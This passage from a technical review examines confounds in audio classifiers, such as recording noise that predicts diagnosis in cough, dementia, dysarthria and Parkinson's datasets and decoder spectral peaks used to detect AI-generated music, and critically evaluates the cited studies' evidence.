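Some researchers have argued against controlling for symptoms during training. *SympCoughNet* (2025) describes a network that uses symptoms to help classify coughs. Its developers reason that symptoms are among the best evidence of COVID-19, and that a network trained without them may learn other confounders instead. They therefore controlled for symptoms only in testing, by scoring the network separately on people who shared a symptom. The ROC-AUC was about 0.94 for men and 0.95 for women, but 0.85 among people with any cough and 0.79 among those with a new continuous cough.

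These scores are much higher than 0.62, but comparing only people with coughs is a weaker control than the British team's matching on all its chosen factors at once. People with coughs can still differ in age, other symptoms and how they joined the study, and any of these may predict infection. The lower scores among people with coughs suggest that part of the network's overall success came from separating people with symptoms from people without them.

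Much of the recent work on coughs concerns tuberculosis, where reported accuracy is again high. Sahoo, Sahoo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for tuberculosis detection from cough sounds*, combined seven studies and found a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 89%. The World Health Organization asks for at least 90% and 70% from a test that selects people for further examination. But of the 14 studies in their wider review, they judged ten to have a high risk of bias in how patients were selected, and only one had tested its system in clinical practice. Some had compared tuberculosis patients with healthy people, so a system that only detected a cough would appear to detect tuberculosis.

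The CODA TB DREAM Challenge, a competition, avoided that problem. According to *Accelerating Cough-Based Algorithms for Pulmonary Tuberculosis Screening*, the organisers used data from 2,143 adults in seven countries who had all been coughing for at least two weeks, so having a cough could not separate the patients with tuberculosis from the others. The ROC-AUCs were between 0.69 and 0.74, lower than in most earlier work. In *External validation of cough-based algorithms for pulmonary tuberculosis screening* (2026), researchers tested the competition's 11 models on 303 coughing adults in Lima, Peru. The ROC-AUCs there ranged from 0.48, which is no better than guessing, to 0.615.

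In *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize*, Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) trained a network much like the competition's best entry and averaged its predictions for each country. Where the share of patients with tuberculosis was 10 percentage points higher, the average predicted probability of tuberculosis was about 12 points higher for patients without the disease and 13 points higher for patients with it. The network seems to have identified the country and predicted roughly the rate of tuberculosis among its patients. It may have identified the country from the phone, since the phone models differed between countries.

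The rate in a country is useful to a doctor, who can find it without recording a cough. When the team balanced the training data by country as well as by diagnosis, removed high frequencies and used a different network, the increase shrank to about 3 points. Because they made these changes together, it is unclear which one helped most.

They also used recordings from Zambia to study the effect of the phone. Several devices often recorded the same cough, so the patients and rooms were the same for each device. Networks trained on one device generally did worse on the others. Because the phone used did not indicate whether a patient was sick, this result is evidence of distribution shift rather than a shortcut. Training on three phones improved performance on a fourth device, even with the same number of recordings.

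Like the British team, Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues compared audio with a simple alternative, in this case a formula based on age, sex, HIV status, weight loss and other clinical facts. Both methods were trained on the Zambian data and did about equally well on other Zambian patients, with ROC-AUCs of 0.76 for audio and 0.75 for the formula. On the competition's data, audio fell to 0.58 and the formula to 0.66. But audio reached 0.74 on deliberate coughs from Kenya, compared with 0.63 on spontaneous ones from the same study. The researchers conclude that coughs probably contain some information about tuberculosis.

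They had balanced place, device and diagnosis in the training data rather than matching individual patients in the test set, so their experiments don't show how much of the remaining signal would survive a matched test like the British one.

A questionnaire is also a weaker alternative to audio for tuberculosis than for COVID-19. About half of the people with confirmed tuberculosis report no symptoms when health workers screen whole populations, according to *Evaluating smartphone-based cough frequency monitoring for tuberculosis screening and triage in Uganda*. Audio could in principle be more useful for finding these people, but the competition's data can't be used to test that because everyone in it had already been coughing for two weeks.

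## Dementia, dysarthria, Parkinson's and depression detectors that work on silent recordings

Researchers have also trained classifiers on short speech recordings to detect illnesses such as Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, depression and dysarthria, a loss of control over the muscles used for speaking. Patients and healthy volunteers have often been recorded in different rooms or with different equipment, so the recording conditions can predict the diagnosis, as the recruitment route did in the COVID-19 data.

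The silence-only test checks for this:

1. The investigator marks where anybody is speaking, using a transcript with timestamps or voice activity detection.
2. The investigator deletes the speech and joins the remaining gaps, which contain room noise, microphone hiss and perhaps some breathing.
3. The investigator trains a new classifier on the gaps, with each person's diagnosis as the label, and tests it on gaps from other people.
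4. The investigator compares its score with guessing and with the score of a classifier trained on speech.

If the new classifier does much better than guessing, something other than speech predicts the diagnosis. As with the duration of silence in spoofing data, this result doesn't prove that a classifier trained on complete recordings uses the same cue.

### The Pitt corpus

The Pitt corpus, collected in the 1980s, is the most widely used English dataset for detecting Alzheimer's from speech. Its participants describe a drawing called "Cookie Theft" to an interviewer. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech network, to distinguish people with Alzheimer's from healthy people. It labelled 97.2% of the recordings correctly, which was suspiciously high because the same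 method reached only 81% on Mandarin recordings of a picture description task. The method also did worse on ADReSS and ADReSSo, two datasets that competition organisers had made from Pitt recordings by removing noise and evening out the volume.

When the team trained the network on silence alone, its accuracy on the Pitt corpus was 98.9%. They then removed noise from the Pitt recordings themselves, adjusted the levels and repeated the experiment:

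| Audio used for training and testing | Pitt | Pitt, processed by the team | Mandarin | ADReSS | ADReSSo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recording | 97.2% | 82.0% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 77.7% |
| Participant's speech | 90.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% | – | – |
| Silence | 98.9% | 63.1% | 57.3% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| Always the more common label | 63% | 63% | 59% | 50% | 51% |

The last row is calculated from the number of people in each group and is approximate, because the team left out some recordings.

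In another experiment, they trained the network on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewer's, keeping the participant's diagnosis as the label. Its accuracy was 83.1% on the Pitt corpus and 64.1% on the Mandarin data.

The interviewers presumably didn't have dementia, so symptoms in the speaker's voice can't explain the 83.1%. But they may have spoken differently to people who were struggling. *Recognizing Dementia from Neuropsychological Tests with State Space Models* (2025) found that a classifier trained only on interviewers' speech did almost as well as one trained only on participants' speech, and attributed this to unconscious interviewer bias. If so, the interviewers gave away the answer much as Clever Hans's questioners did. This is less likely to explain the Pitt result, because Liu and colleagues' network was trained only on participants and would have had to find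 the same pattern in the interviewers' speech. The background noise, which was the same for both voices, is a simpler explanation.

The Mandarin data helps rule out the explanation that the pauses of people with Alzheimer's always sound distinctive, perhaps because of their breathing. It also makes a general error, such as labels leaking into the test, less likely. But the team had only 65 silent recordings in Mandarin, compared with 260 from the Pitt corpus, so the network could have missed a weaker cue. A simpler classifier using hand-made features reached 87.6% on the Pitt silences and 55.5% on the Mandarin ones, so the Pitt cue was not specific to one network.

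ADReSS and ADReSSo come from the same interviews as the Pitt corpus, so the patients or the task probably did not cause the 98.9%. The team's own processing is a more direct test of background noise. It estimated the level of steady noise in each frequency band, muted sound below it, and scaled each recording to the same peak level. Accuracy on silence fell to 63.1%, almost exactly the score for always answering "Alzheimer's". On the Mandarin data, the same processing changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points. This control suggests the processing did not simply damage the speech, and that much of the original 97.2% came from recording conditions.

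The 61.3% for ADReSSo is still a concern because the two groups in that dataset are nearly equal in size, which puts the score about ten points above guessing, or three standard errors with 235 recordings. Gauder, Riera and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets*, also found that non-speech segments predicted the diagnosis, with an average ROC-AUC of up to 0.66. The organisers' cleaning of the recordings did not consistently lower the ROC-AUC.

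The team suspected that the original MP3 files had influenced the result. Sixteen of the 77 control recordings had a constant bit rate, while all the other recordings had a variable one. A classifier that recognised those 16 and guessed the rest would have a ROC-AUC of about 0.60, so this could explain part of the result. However, the difference was clearest between 14 and 16 kHz, and the team's resampling had removed everything above 8 kHz. If the classifier used the bit rate, it must have detected it from other traces in the audio.

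### Pauses as a symptom

Silence can be a legitimate cue for dementia. *The order in speech disorder* (2025), a review of clinical speech classifiers, reports that several studies of Alzheimer's and mild cognitive impairment found the number and length of pauses useful. *Acoustic Biomarkers for Alzheimer's Disease Detection from Spontaneous Speech* (2026) also lists more frequent pauses as a candidate marker. A classifier that measured these pauses would be using a symptom, so it wouldn't be a horse.

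The Pitt experiment removed most of this information. Liu and colleagues joined all the silences in a recording into one piece and used at most its first 35 seconds. Ten one-second pauses and one ten-second pause both became ten seconds of silence.

Timing probably contributed very little to the 98.9%, although some information about it could have survived. Ten short pauses leave nine joins, which a network might detect as sudden changes in the noise. The network may also have had access to each piece's total length. Pitt recordings last only about 70 seconds on average, yet the team obtained silence from 260 of their 267 participants, so many of the pieces were probably shorter than 35 seconds. But the network did no better than guessing on the Mandarin silences, which had similar joins and lengths, or on the Pitt pieces after the team's noise removal, which left their lengths unchanged.

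This result shows that the Pitt silences contain a strong cue besides timing, but it doesn't show that pauses are useless for diagnosis. Researchers could test whether pauses help by keeping their timing and setting the audio within them to zero, as others did with spoofing data.

In *Recognizing Dementia*, including silence raised the classifier's ROC-AUC by 10% to 15% when it separated healthy people from people with dementia. The paper suggests that the silences revealed hesitation and trouble finding words. This is plausible, but the classifier also received the sound of the gaps, so background noise could account for some of the gain. Silence added only 0% to 2% when the classifier also had to identify mild cognitive impairment.

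For datasets with uneven recording conditions, Gauder and colleagues recommend using only transcripts or features from manual annotation. Pause lengths measured by hand, for example, contain no microphone hiss. Automatic measurements are less safe because noise affects where software places the boundaries of speech.

### UA-Speech and TORGO

The same problem had already appeared in dysarthria research. In *On Using the UA-Speech and TORGO Databases*, Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022) examined two collections made for developing speech recognition software. Varied recording conditions can help with that, but other researchers had also used the collections to test dysarthria classifiers.

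They first estimated each recording's signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of the speech with that of the noise. In UA-Speech it averaged 3.7 decibels for control speakers and −7.6 for speakers with dysarthria. In TORGO the averages were 2.1 and −4.0. The 11.3-decibel gap in UA-Speech means that noise was about 13 times as strong relative to speech in the dysarthric speakers' recordings. A quieter voice can lower the ratio, as can a noisier room, and dysarthria can affect loudness, so these figures alone do not prove that the rooms or equipment differed.

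The team then trained seven kinds of classifier on speech or non-speech segments, leaving out one speaker at a time for testing. These are five of the results:

| Classifier | UA-Speech, speech | UA-Speech, non-speech | TORGO, speech | TORGO, non-speech | TORGO, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, spectral shape | 81.0% | 100.0% | 60.0% | 88.9% | 57.8% |
| Support vector machine, sparsity of the spectrum | 94.0% | 96.4% | 73.3% | 93.3% | 73.3% |
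| Convolutional network | 95.2% | 97.6% | 53.3% | 77.8% | 68.9% |
| Network trained to compress spectrograms | 98.8% | 100.0% | 71.1% | 100.0% | 91.1% |
| Frozen wav2vec 2.0 | 54.8% | 58.3% | 55.6% | 57.8% | 57.8% |

A classifier that always gave the more common label would score about 54% on UA-Speech. Most classifiers scored far higher using only the non-speech segments, so those segments clearly predict the label. The results are weaker evidence that non-speech predicts the label better than speech does, because non-speech made up 70% of the UA-Speech audio and 62% of the TORGO audio, so the classifiers had more of it to learn from.

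The last column also shows that a classifier may not use an available cue. The first support vector machine reached 88.9% on TORGO's non-speech segments but only 57.8% on complete recordings. Mixing speech into its features seems to have hidden the cue. The network trained to compress spectrograms still reached 91.1% on complete recordings, so it is much more likely to be a horse.

Schu and colleagues suggest that frozen wav2vec 2.0 was less sensitive to noise because its pretraining had included noisy speech. But the model was hardly better than guessing on speech either, so this robustness wasn't useful. When they trained part of the network further on UA-Speech, it reached 97.6% on non-speech.

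The small number of speakers limits the precision of all these results. The paper lists 14 speakers in TORGO, but its accuracies are consistent with 15, the number that others report. With 15 speakers, classifying one differently changes the accuracy by nearly seven percentage points.

### An audit of five corpora

In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) applied the test to five datasets. They compared full recordings with silence and with the first second of each file, which often contains no speech. They used three sets of features and repeated each test after removing noise. The table gives their results with wav2vec 2.0 embeddings. The scores are weighted F1, the average of the classes' F-scores weighted by class size.

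| Dataset | What the label is | People | Full | First second | Silence | Silence, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria | 15 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Extended DAIC | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 128 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's | 112 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's | 37 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

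Jouaiti and Ma conclude that detectors often did as well on silence as on full recordings. This is true of the first three rows, but each needs qualifying.

They trained on about 80% of the speakers and tested on the rest, so the TORGO score comes from about three people. The 0.90 is consistent with Schu and colleagues' earlier findings, but would be weak evidence by itself.

In Extended DAIC, 209 of the 275 people are not depressed, so a program that labelled everyone "not depressed" would have a weighted F1 of about 0.66. Silent recordings scored 0.66 and 0.67 with the other two sets of features, which is no evidence that silence predicts depression. The 0.74 in the table is only modestly higher. The full recordings also scored only 0.66 to 0.75. A classifier that had learned little from either kind of recording would produce similar scores for both, so the equal scores don't show that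 depression detectors rely on noise.

Everyone in UCLASS stutters, so no classifier could use it to separate people who stutter from people who don't. Jouaiti and Ma instead tested whether a classifier could identify where each recording was made, such as a clinic or University College London. The high score shows that silence identifies the site.

Results on the Parkinson's datasets were mixed. On MDVR-KCL, the classifiers scored between 0.46 and 0.59 on silence across the three feature sets, and between 0.74 and 0.87 on full recordings. Guessing would score about 0.5, so the classifiers seem to have needed speech. On NeuroVoz, they scored between 0.65 and 0.71 on silence, not far below their scores on full recordings, even though the dataset's creators report using the same equipment and conditions for everyone. The NeuroVoz score for the first second is harder to interpret because 90%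 of the files contain speech in that second.

Small test sets may also explain some odd results. With one set of features, removing noise raised the score for silence on MDVR-KCL from 0.52 to 0.87. There is no obvious reason why cleaning the gaps between words would make Parkinson's so much easier to detect, and the test set had only about seven people. The paper uses one split per dataset and gives no confidence intervals, so readers cannot tell which differences are larger than chance would produce.

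The parts labelled as silence may also have included some speech. The software counted sound as speech only if it was at least 80% confident, unless it found no speech in a file. Its confidence could easily fall below that threshold for weak or slurred speech, especially from people with dysarthria.

Jouaiti and Ma also tried to identify the cue in TORGO. The most influential features in one classifier were related to loudness, which depends partly on the microphone's position and the recording level. After they gave every recording the same average level, the score was still 0.92 for silence and 0.83 for full recordings. Loudness may have contributed to the original score, but the classifier could do just as well without it. They acknowledge that they have not identified where the cues come from or shown that the cues account for the whole score.

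### Whether noise removal repairs a dataset

If a classifier scores lower on silence alone after noise removal, the cue may have disappeared from the whole recording or only from the gaps between speech. Noise removal makes the gaps nearly silent, but speech loud enough to pass through still carries the room's echoes, the microphone's frequency response and traces of compression. Gauder and colleagues warn that a classifier may exploit differences in these features of the speech even when it scores close to chance on non-speech.

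A Spanish-language dataset of 39 people from a clinic in Chile is a likely example. Classifiers predicted Alzheimer's from its non-speech segments with an average ROC-AUC of up to 0.75. Of the 21 pat
ients' files, 16 had a sampling rate of 11,025 Hz, compared with two of the 18 control files. Ten control files but no patient files used the AAC codec. Noise removal alone did not help, but evening out the loudness before removing noise brought the score closer to chance. Neither step reverses a codec's effects on speech, so the dataset could still contain the cue.

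To test noise removal, Amiri, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity*, planted a cue in clean speech recordings of four emotions by giving each emotion its own background noise, such as a kitchen or a park. A classifier trained and tested on the clean speech averaged 59.3% accuracy across the emotions. When the noise had a tenth of the energy of the speech, a classifier trained on the noisy recordings scored 94.4% on recordings with similar noise but 28.2% on clean speech, where guessing would give 25%.

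The team then cleaned the noisy recordings with a neural network before training and testing, and accuracy was still 85.4%. Cleaning could not have added information about emotion that the original speech lacked, so the 26 points above 59.3% must have come from leftover noise or from distortions that varied with the type of noise. This is strong evidence that noise removal can leave a cue that a classifier can use. It doesn't show how often this happens in clinical data, where the cues are usually weaker and other noise removal software may leave different traces.

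An alternative is to add noise so that it no longer predicts the label. Amiri and Kodrasi (2024), in *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection*, extracted background noise from the gaps in one group's recordings and added it to the other group's. For a healthy speaker, the training recording becomes:

healthy recording + √(P_healthy / P_patient) × patient's noise

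Here P is the average power of each person's speech. The patient's recording gets the healthy speaker's noise, scaled by the inverse ratio. This scaling keeps each noise equally strong relative to the speech in both recordings.

They tested this on 50 people with Parkinson's and 50 without, adding different noises to the two groups' recordings at a hundredth of the speech's energy. Before the repair, a convolutional network was 99.9% accurate on noisy recordings and 54.1% on clean ones. Afterwards it scored 76.3% and 67.4%. The remaining gap came mainly from errors in estimating the noise, since it shrank to about two points when they used the exact noise they had added.

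With four emotions, the repair worked only when each recording received noise from all three other classes. The extra noise made the task harder, and accuracy on clean speech stayed below 59.3%. The method deals only with sound added to the speech, so it would not remove differences in codecs or echoes.

### Testing on other recordings

In *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on original and denoised versions of the Pitt corpus and tested them on the Lu corpus, a separate set of descriptions of the same picture. The classifier trained on the original Pitt recordings did best, with an F-score of 0.74 averaged over the two classes. Denoising the training and test recordings with the same software worked better than denoising only the training set, but worse than denoising neither.

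This is surprising if a classifier trained on the original Pitt corpus mainly learns to recognise background noise, because the Lu recordings were made under different conditions. Sun and colleagues also found similar scores for the original and cleaned Pitt recordings when they trained and tested on the same version, whereas Liu and colleagues found a 15-point gap. One possible reason is that Sun and colleagues kept their pretrained speech network frozen, while Liu and colleagues trained theirs further. This would fit the dysarthria results, where further training made wav2vec 2.0 much better at using non-speech.

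The Lu corpus has only 56 recordings, so a score of 0.74 is uncertain by about 11 points either way, and the ranking of the training sets could easily change with more data. The experiment gives good reason not to assume that cleaning helps, but it doesn't show that cleaning generally does harm. The result also affects how to read older papers, because DementiaBank distributes both original and noise-reduced versions of the Pitt corpus, and authors often don't say which they used.

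Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, changed the noise in ADReSSo recordings without retraining the classifiers. With features from the first layer of one pretrained network, artificial noise changed up to 51% of the diagnoses, even though the participants could still be heard. Artificial echoes changed up to 8%. Echo had less influence than noise even though a measure of echo had differed between patients and healthy people in the training set, while the estimated noise level had not differed significantly between them in the original data.

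The team conclude that similar noise levels in both groups do not guarantee a robust classifier. This is a fair warning, but the changed diagnoses are better evidence of distribution shift than of a shortcut. The strongest added noise had as much energy as the speech, which could cause even a classifier that relied entirely on the voice to fail.

For Parkinson's, Kopar, Gijsen and colleagues (2026), in *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?*, tested classifiers on progressively less familiar recordings. They used nine pretrained networks and one set of hand-made features, with datasets in Spanish, German and Czech. These are the average changes in balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity:

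| What changed in the test | Average change |
|---|---|
| A second recording of the same people | −1.9 points |
| Different recording conditions, same language | −12.5 points |
| Another dataset in another language | −16.3 points |

When people read a text aloud, classifiers trained on clean recordings lost 16.3 points on noisy ones, while those trained on noisy recordings lost 6.6 points on clean ones. Distribution shift could also explain these losses, but they show that a score from one dataset is a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

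The team also tested the classifiers on German speakers with Parkinson's or dementia, mostly on tasks unlike those in the training data. Of 540 combinations of training data, task and features, only nine separated people with Parkinson's from healthy people even moderately well. With 18 people in each group, some of these results could be luck. In all nine, the classifiers gave people with dementia similarly high probabilities of having Parkinson's, so they may have detected a general difference between ill and healthy speakers. A test set containing only Parkinson's patients and healthy volunteers would not reveal this.

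## Detectors of AI-generated music

A classifier can often tell patients from healthy volunteers because researchers recorded the two groups under different conditions. Datasets of AI-generated and human-made songs pose a similar problem because the two kinds of songs come from different sources.

Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of its new music on peak days. These tracks attract 1% to 3% of streams, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. These figures depend on Deezer's own detector, so they include its false alarms and omit the AI tracks it misses. Errors also affect musicians, because Deezer keeps flagged tracks out of its recommendations. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) announces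 that it will also delete AI tracks that nobody has streamed for at least six months.

### What else separates the two classes

If a researcher downloads AI songs from a generator's website and human songs from a public archive, the two collections will probably differ in genre, loudness, file format and mastering. *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025) gives the example of the generator Riffusion, which exported every song as an MP3 file at 192 kilobits per second. A classifier could recognise those songs by their compression alone.

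Bordovský (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Piano Music with a Spectrogram CNN*, trained a network using only 81 piano tracks, 39 generated by Suno and 42 by people. Of these, 17 were held out for validation. The network's accuracy on three-second clips from those 17 was in the mid-to-high 90s and sometimes reached 100%. Bordovský thought this implausible and compared the two classes. The AI tracks were louder, with a mean level of 0.127 against 0.098, and contained almost nothing above 18 kHz, whereas the human recordings reached 20 to 22 kHz.

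These differences may not explain the score. Bordovský's spectrograms stopped at 16 kHz, which would have hidden the cutoff, and the software scaled each one to its own loudest point, which would have hidden much of the loudness difference. After Bordovský gave all the tracks the same loudness and frequency limit, accuracy varied between 70.6% and 99.2% during training and ended at 89.0%. The human recordings were still brighter, perhaps because Suno reproduces piano hammers poorly or because engineers had mastered those recordings differently. Removing more differences doesn't show which explanation is right, and a detector couldn't work if the two classes became identical.

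### The same songs with and without a decoder

Afchar and colleagues, who work at Deezer, avoided most of these differences by using the same songs in both classes. Many music generators have two parts. One produces a compressed description of the music, and the other, a decoder, turns this description into a waveform. Developers usually train the decoder together with an encoder that compresses real audio, so the pair can also process an existing song. The team used this to build its dataset:

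1. They took 25,000 real tracks in 16 genres from FMA, an open music collection.
2. They passed each track through nine encoder-decoder settings from four families, called Encodec, DAC, Musika and GriffinMel.
3. They saved each reconstruction at the same bitrate as the original.
4. They kept each song and its reconstructions on the same side of the train-test split.
5. They trained a convolutional network to separate originals from reconstructions, using 0.8-second snippets with everything above 16 kHz removed.

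Each pair has the same melody, performers and genre, so none of these can predict the label. The best network was 99.8% accurate. It also recognised 99.9% of 2,500 snippets from MusicGen, a generator that uses Encodec's decoder. Those snippets came from only 50 tracks, but the result shows that a detector trained without any AI-composed music can recognise some of it.

Pairing may have left one confounder. FMA's tracks are already MP3 files, so saving a reconstruction as an MP3 compresses it a second time, while the originals may have been compressed only once. Another experiment suggests that the detector is unlikely to have relied on this difference. Networks trained on a single decoder setting worked well on other settings from the same family but usually detected almost none of the reconstructions from other families, even though traces of double compression would have been present in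 all of them.

### Pitch shifts, noise and re-encoding

The team then altered the test recordings without retraining the network. These are some of the accuracies:

| Change | Overall | Encodec, 24 kbps | DAC, 14 kbps | Musika | Real songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Equalisation | 97.6% | 95.1% | 91.8% | 97.8% | 99.7% |
| Time stretch | 88.6% | 72.5% | 79.2% | 76.5% | 99.4% |
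| Pitch shift | 66.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 96.4% | 99.4% |
| White noise | 66.6% | 23.0% | 50.3% | 16.9% | 99.9% |
| AAC compression, 64 kbps | 58.4% | 0.8% | 3.3% | 40.7% | 99.7% |

Real songs count for half of the overall score, so a program that labelled every song "real" would score 50%. This is how the detector could score 66.6% overall after a pitch shift of at most two semitones while failing almost completely on Encodec and DAC.

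None of the changes reduced accuracy on real songs by much. Afchar and colleagues suggest that the network responds to traces of particular decoders and defaults to "real" when it detects none. Bordovský's classifier may have done the same, since it labelled two punk rock songs "real" with full confidence, although one was AI-generated. A "real" label from such a detector is weak evidence that a person made the song.

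Further training on altered recordings, or on output from a new decoder, reliably restored high accuracy. The network had therefore failed because the recordings were unfamiliar, not because the changes had destroyed all the evidence. The team doesn't consider retraining a lasting solution, because there will always be another manipulation or generator that the training data lacks.

### Why decoders leave peaks

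A later Deezer paper, *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), explains one of these traces. A decoder starts with a short sequence of numbers and lengthens it in stages. In a common design, a stage with stride k inserts k − 1 zeros after each number, then applies a short learned filter. When k is 2, inserting the zeros turns 1, 1, 1, 1 into 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The constant signal now alternates at a fixed rate, which is a tone.

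More generally, inserting zeros copies the signal's spectrum to every multiple of its original sampling rate, f. Signals inside a network usually have an average other than zero, which amounts to a strong component at 0 Hz. The copies of this component appear as narrow peaks at:

0, f, 2f, 3f, … up to kf/2

For example, a stage with stride 8 that receives 6,000 numbers per second produces 48,000, with peaks at 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24 kHz. Each later stage copies the peaks from earlier ones. Encodec has strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, which multiply to 320, so it can produce 161 peaks, spaced 150 Hz apart at a sampling rate of 48 kHz.

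The learned filters could in principle cancel the peaks, but they have so few parameters that they are unlikely to remove them all. The peaks' positions should therefore depend on the decoder's design, not its training. To test this, the team trained DAC once on each of two music collections and twice on a third, from different random starting points. The peaks were in the same places each time, with slightly different heights. Speech decoders can leave similar marks. *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* (2026) reports peaks near 6 and 10 kHz in 200 recordings from the speech generator CosyVoice2.

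Peaks at fixed frequencies could explain many of the results in the earlier table. Raising the pitch by two semitones moves a peak from 6,000 Hz to about 6,735 Hz, whereas equalisation and time stretching do not move it. But the network still recognised Musika's reconstructions after a pitch shift, so it probably used some other trace for those.

The team also built a much simpler detector. It averages a track's spectrum over time to blur out the melody, subtracts the local minimum around each frequency, and passes the remaining peaks to a logistic regression. On the paired data, it correctly classified more than 99.6% of the tracks in each class.

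In a test on commercial generators, the detector recognised all the tracks from the versions of Suno and Udio in its training data, and at least 99.9% from two other Suno versions. It recognised only 39.8% from another Udio version, Udio 32, perhaps because that version has a different decoder. The test was not paired: the AI songs came from the SONICS dataset and the real ones from FMA, so differences between the datasets could have helped the detector. Using only narrow peaks reduces that risk, because it discards most information about loudness and genre.

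### Tests on songs by Suno and Udio users

In the doctoral thesis *Perspectives on AI and Music* (KTH, 2025), supervised by Sturm, Cros Vila tested detectors on songs that people had made and released on Suno and Udio. *The AI Music Arms Race* (Cros Vila, Sturm and colleagues, 2025) first reported the experiments. The team collected 10,000 songs from each platform and 10,000 human-made recordings listed in the Million Song Dataset. They trained their own detectors on embeddings from a pretrained audio network and compared them with IRCAM Amplify's commercial detector and the open detector SpecTTTra.

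The commercial detector had an F-score of 0.988 for AI music, and the team's best reported F-score was 0.969. But the commercial detector also labelled 4.7% of the human-made music as AI. At that rate, a service receiving 90,000 human-made tracks a day would wrongly flag about 4,200.

SpecTTTra labelled 75.3% of Cros Vila's Udio songs as human-made. Its developers had reported that it recognised 96% of the SONICS dataset's songs from Udio 32, a version absent from its training data. The SONICS songs came from systematically varied prompts, while Cros Vila's came from ordinary users, and the generator versions may also have differed. The detector's SONICS score did not predict its performance on Cros Vila's songs well, but it is unclear which difference caused the drop.

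All the detectors did badly on Boomy, a platform the team had kept out of training. The commercial detector recognised 6% of Boomy's songs, and the team's best detector recognised 24%. Detectors trained on Udio worked well on Suno, but those trained on Suno did poorly on Udio. About a month after the team submitted the paper, IRCAM Amplify announced that its detector could now recognise Boomy. Afchar and colleagues had predicted this kind of continual patching.

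Resampling AI songs from 48 kHz to 22.05 kHz made detectors label them as human-made. Cros Vila suggests that the detectors may use spurious correlations. But resampling also removes everything above about 11 kHz, including any peaks the decoder left there, so a detector that relied entirely on genuine traces of generation could fail in the same way.

The team's human recordings came from YouTube links and its AI songs from the generators' websites, so differences in compression could have raised the scores. The Million Song Dataset contains mostly Western popular music, and Cros Vila warns that detectors trained on it may flag human music from other traditions as AI-generated.

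### Newer detectors

Researchers have since tried to make detectors tolerate changes in pitch and speed. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) places the spectrum on a logarithmic frequency scale. Speeding up a song by a factor c changes every frequency f to cf, and because log(cf) = log c + log f, the whole pattern of peaks shifts by log c. The detector can therefore slide one learned pattern along the scale and keep the best match, whose position also gives an estimate of the speed change. This counters one known way to evade detection, but it still works only if the generator leaves a pattern the detector has learned.

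In recent tests, performance also depends heavily on the music. *MUSEBENCH* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 97.6% for Deezer's peak-based detector in its default test, but finds that altered songs and songs made jointly by people and AI can substantially affect detectors' performance. Batra and colleagues, in *Melody or Machine*, report an F-score of 0.993 for their detector on SONICS and 0.925 on a harder benchmark meant to test detection of music from unseen generators. According to *AI-generated music detection in broadcast monitoring* (2026), existing detectors fail on television audio, where music is often brief and partly covered by speech. Short excerpts should be especially difficult for the peak-based method, which averages over a track to separate the peaks from the melody.

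### Right cue or horse's cue?

A decoder trace is arguably the right cue because generation causes it. The paired experiments show that a detector can use it without relying on genre or melody. In the terms used earlier for fake speech, the peaks are synthesis traces rather than pipeline artefacts. A streaming service wants to know how a recording was made, and a detector that ignores musical style is less likely to flag a person for playing unusual music.

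The counterargument is that a decoder trace and AI authorship can occur separately. Every "synthetic" song in the paired training data was originally a real recording. The network learned to detect decoders, and it would misclassify human music that had passed through one. Such music could become common, since Cros Vila notes that streaming services are adopting neural compression methods such as Encodec. Conversely, musicians could perform an AI-written song on real instruments and leave no decoder trace. A new generator can also produce AI music without the familiar peaks, as Udio 32 may have done.

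Whether such a detector is a horse depends on the use case, as it did for tempo in dance music. If a company sells it as a detector for the output of named generators, the trace is relevant, and missing a new generator is a gap in coverage. If the company sells it as a test for AI music in general, the detector is a horse, because its score depends on a property that AI music need not have. Deezer's description is closer to the first case. Deezer names Suno, Udio and Riffusion and says it can add similar generators when it has examples, although it also reports progress on detecting AI music without such examples.

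A detector could instead use a song's content. *AI-Generated Song Detection via Lyrics Transcripts* (Frohmann, Epure and colleagues, 2025) uses transcribed lyrics, which a new decoder or a small pitch shift should leave largely intact. But instrumental music has no words, and such a detector might flag a person for singing AI-written lyrics.

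## Audio language models that answer without the audio

An audio language model can score well on its field's standard tests without any audio, because the wording of the questions contains cues to the answers. Detectors of AI-generated music, by contrast, need a recording, though they may rely on the wrong property of it.

An audio language model is a large language model that also accepts sound. An encoder network turns the recording into vectors, a small adapter converts them into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes an answer. Developers usually start from a trained language model, so the system contains a lot of knowledge about music, animals and machines before it is trained on any audio.

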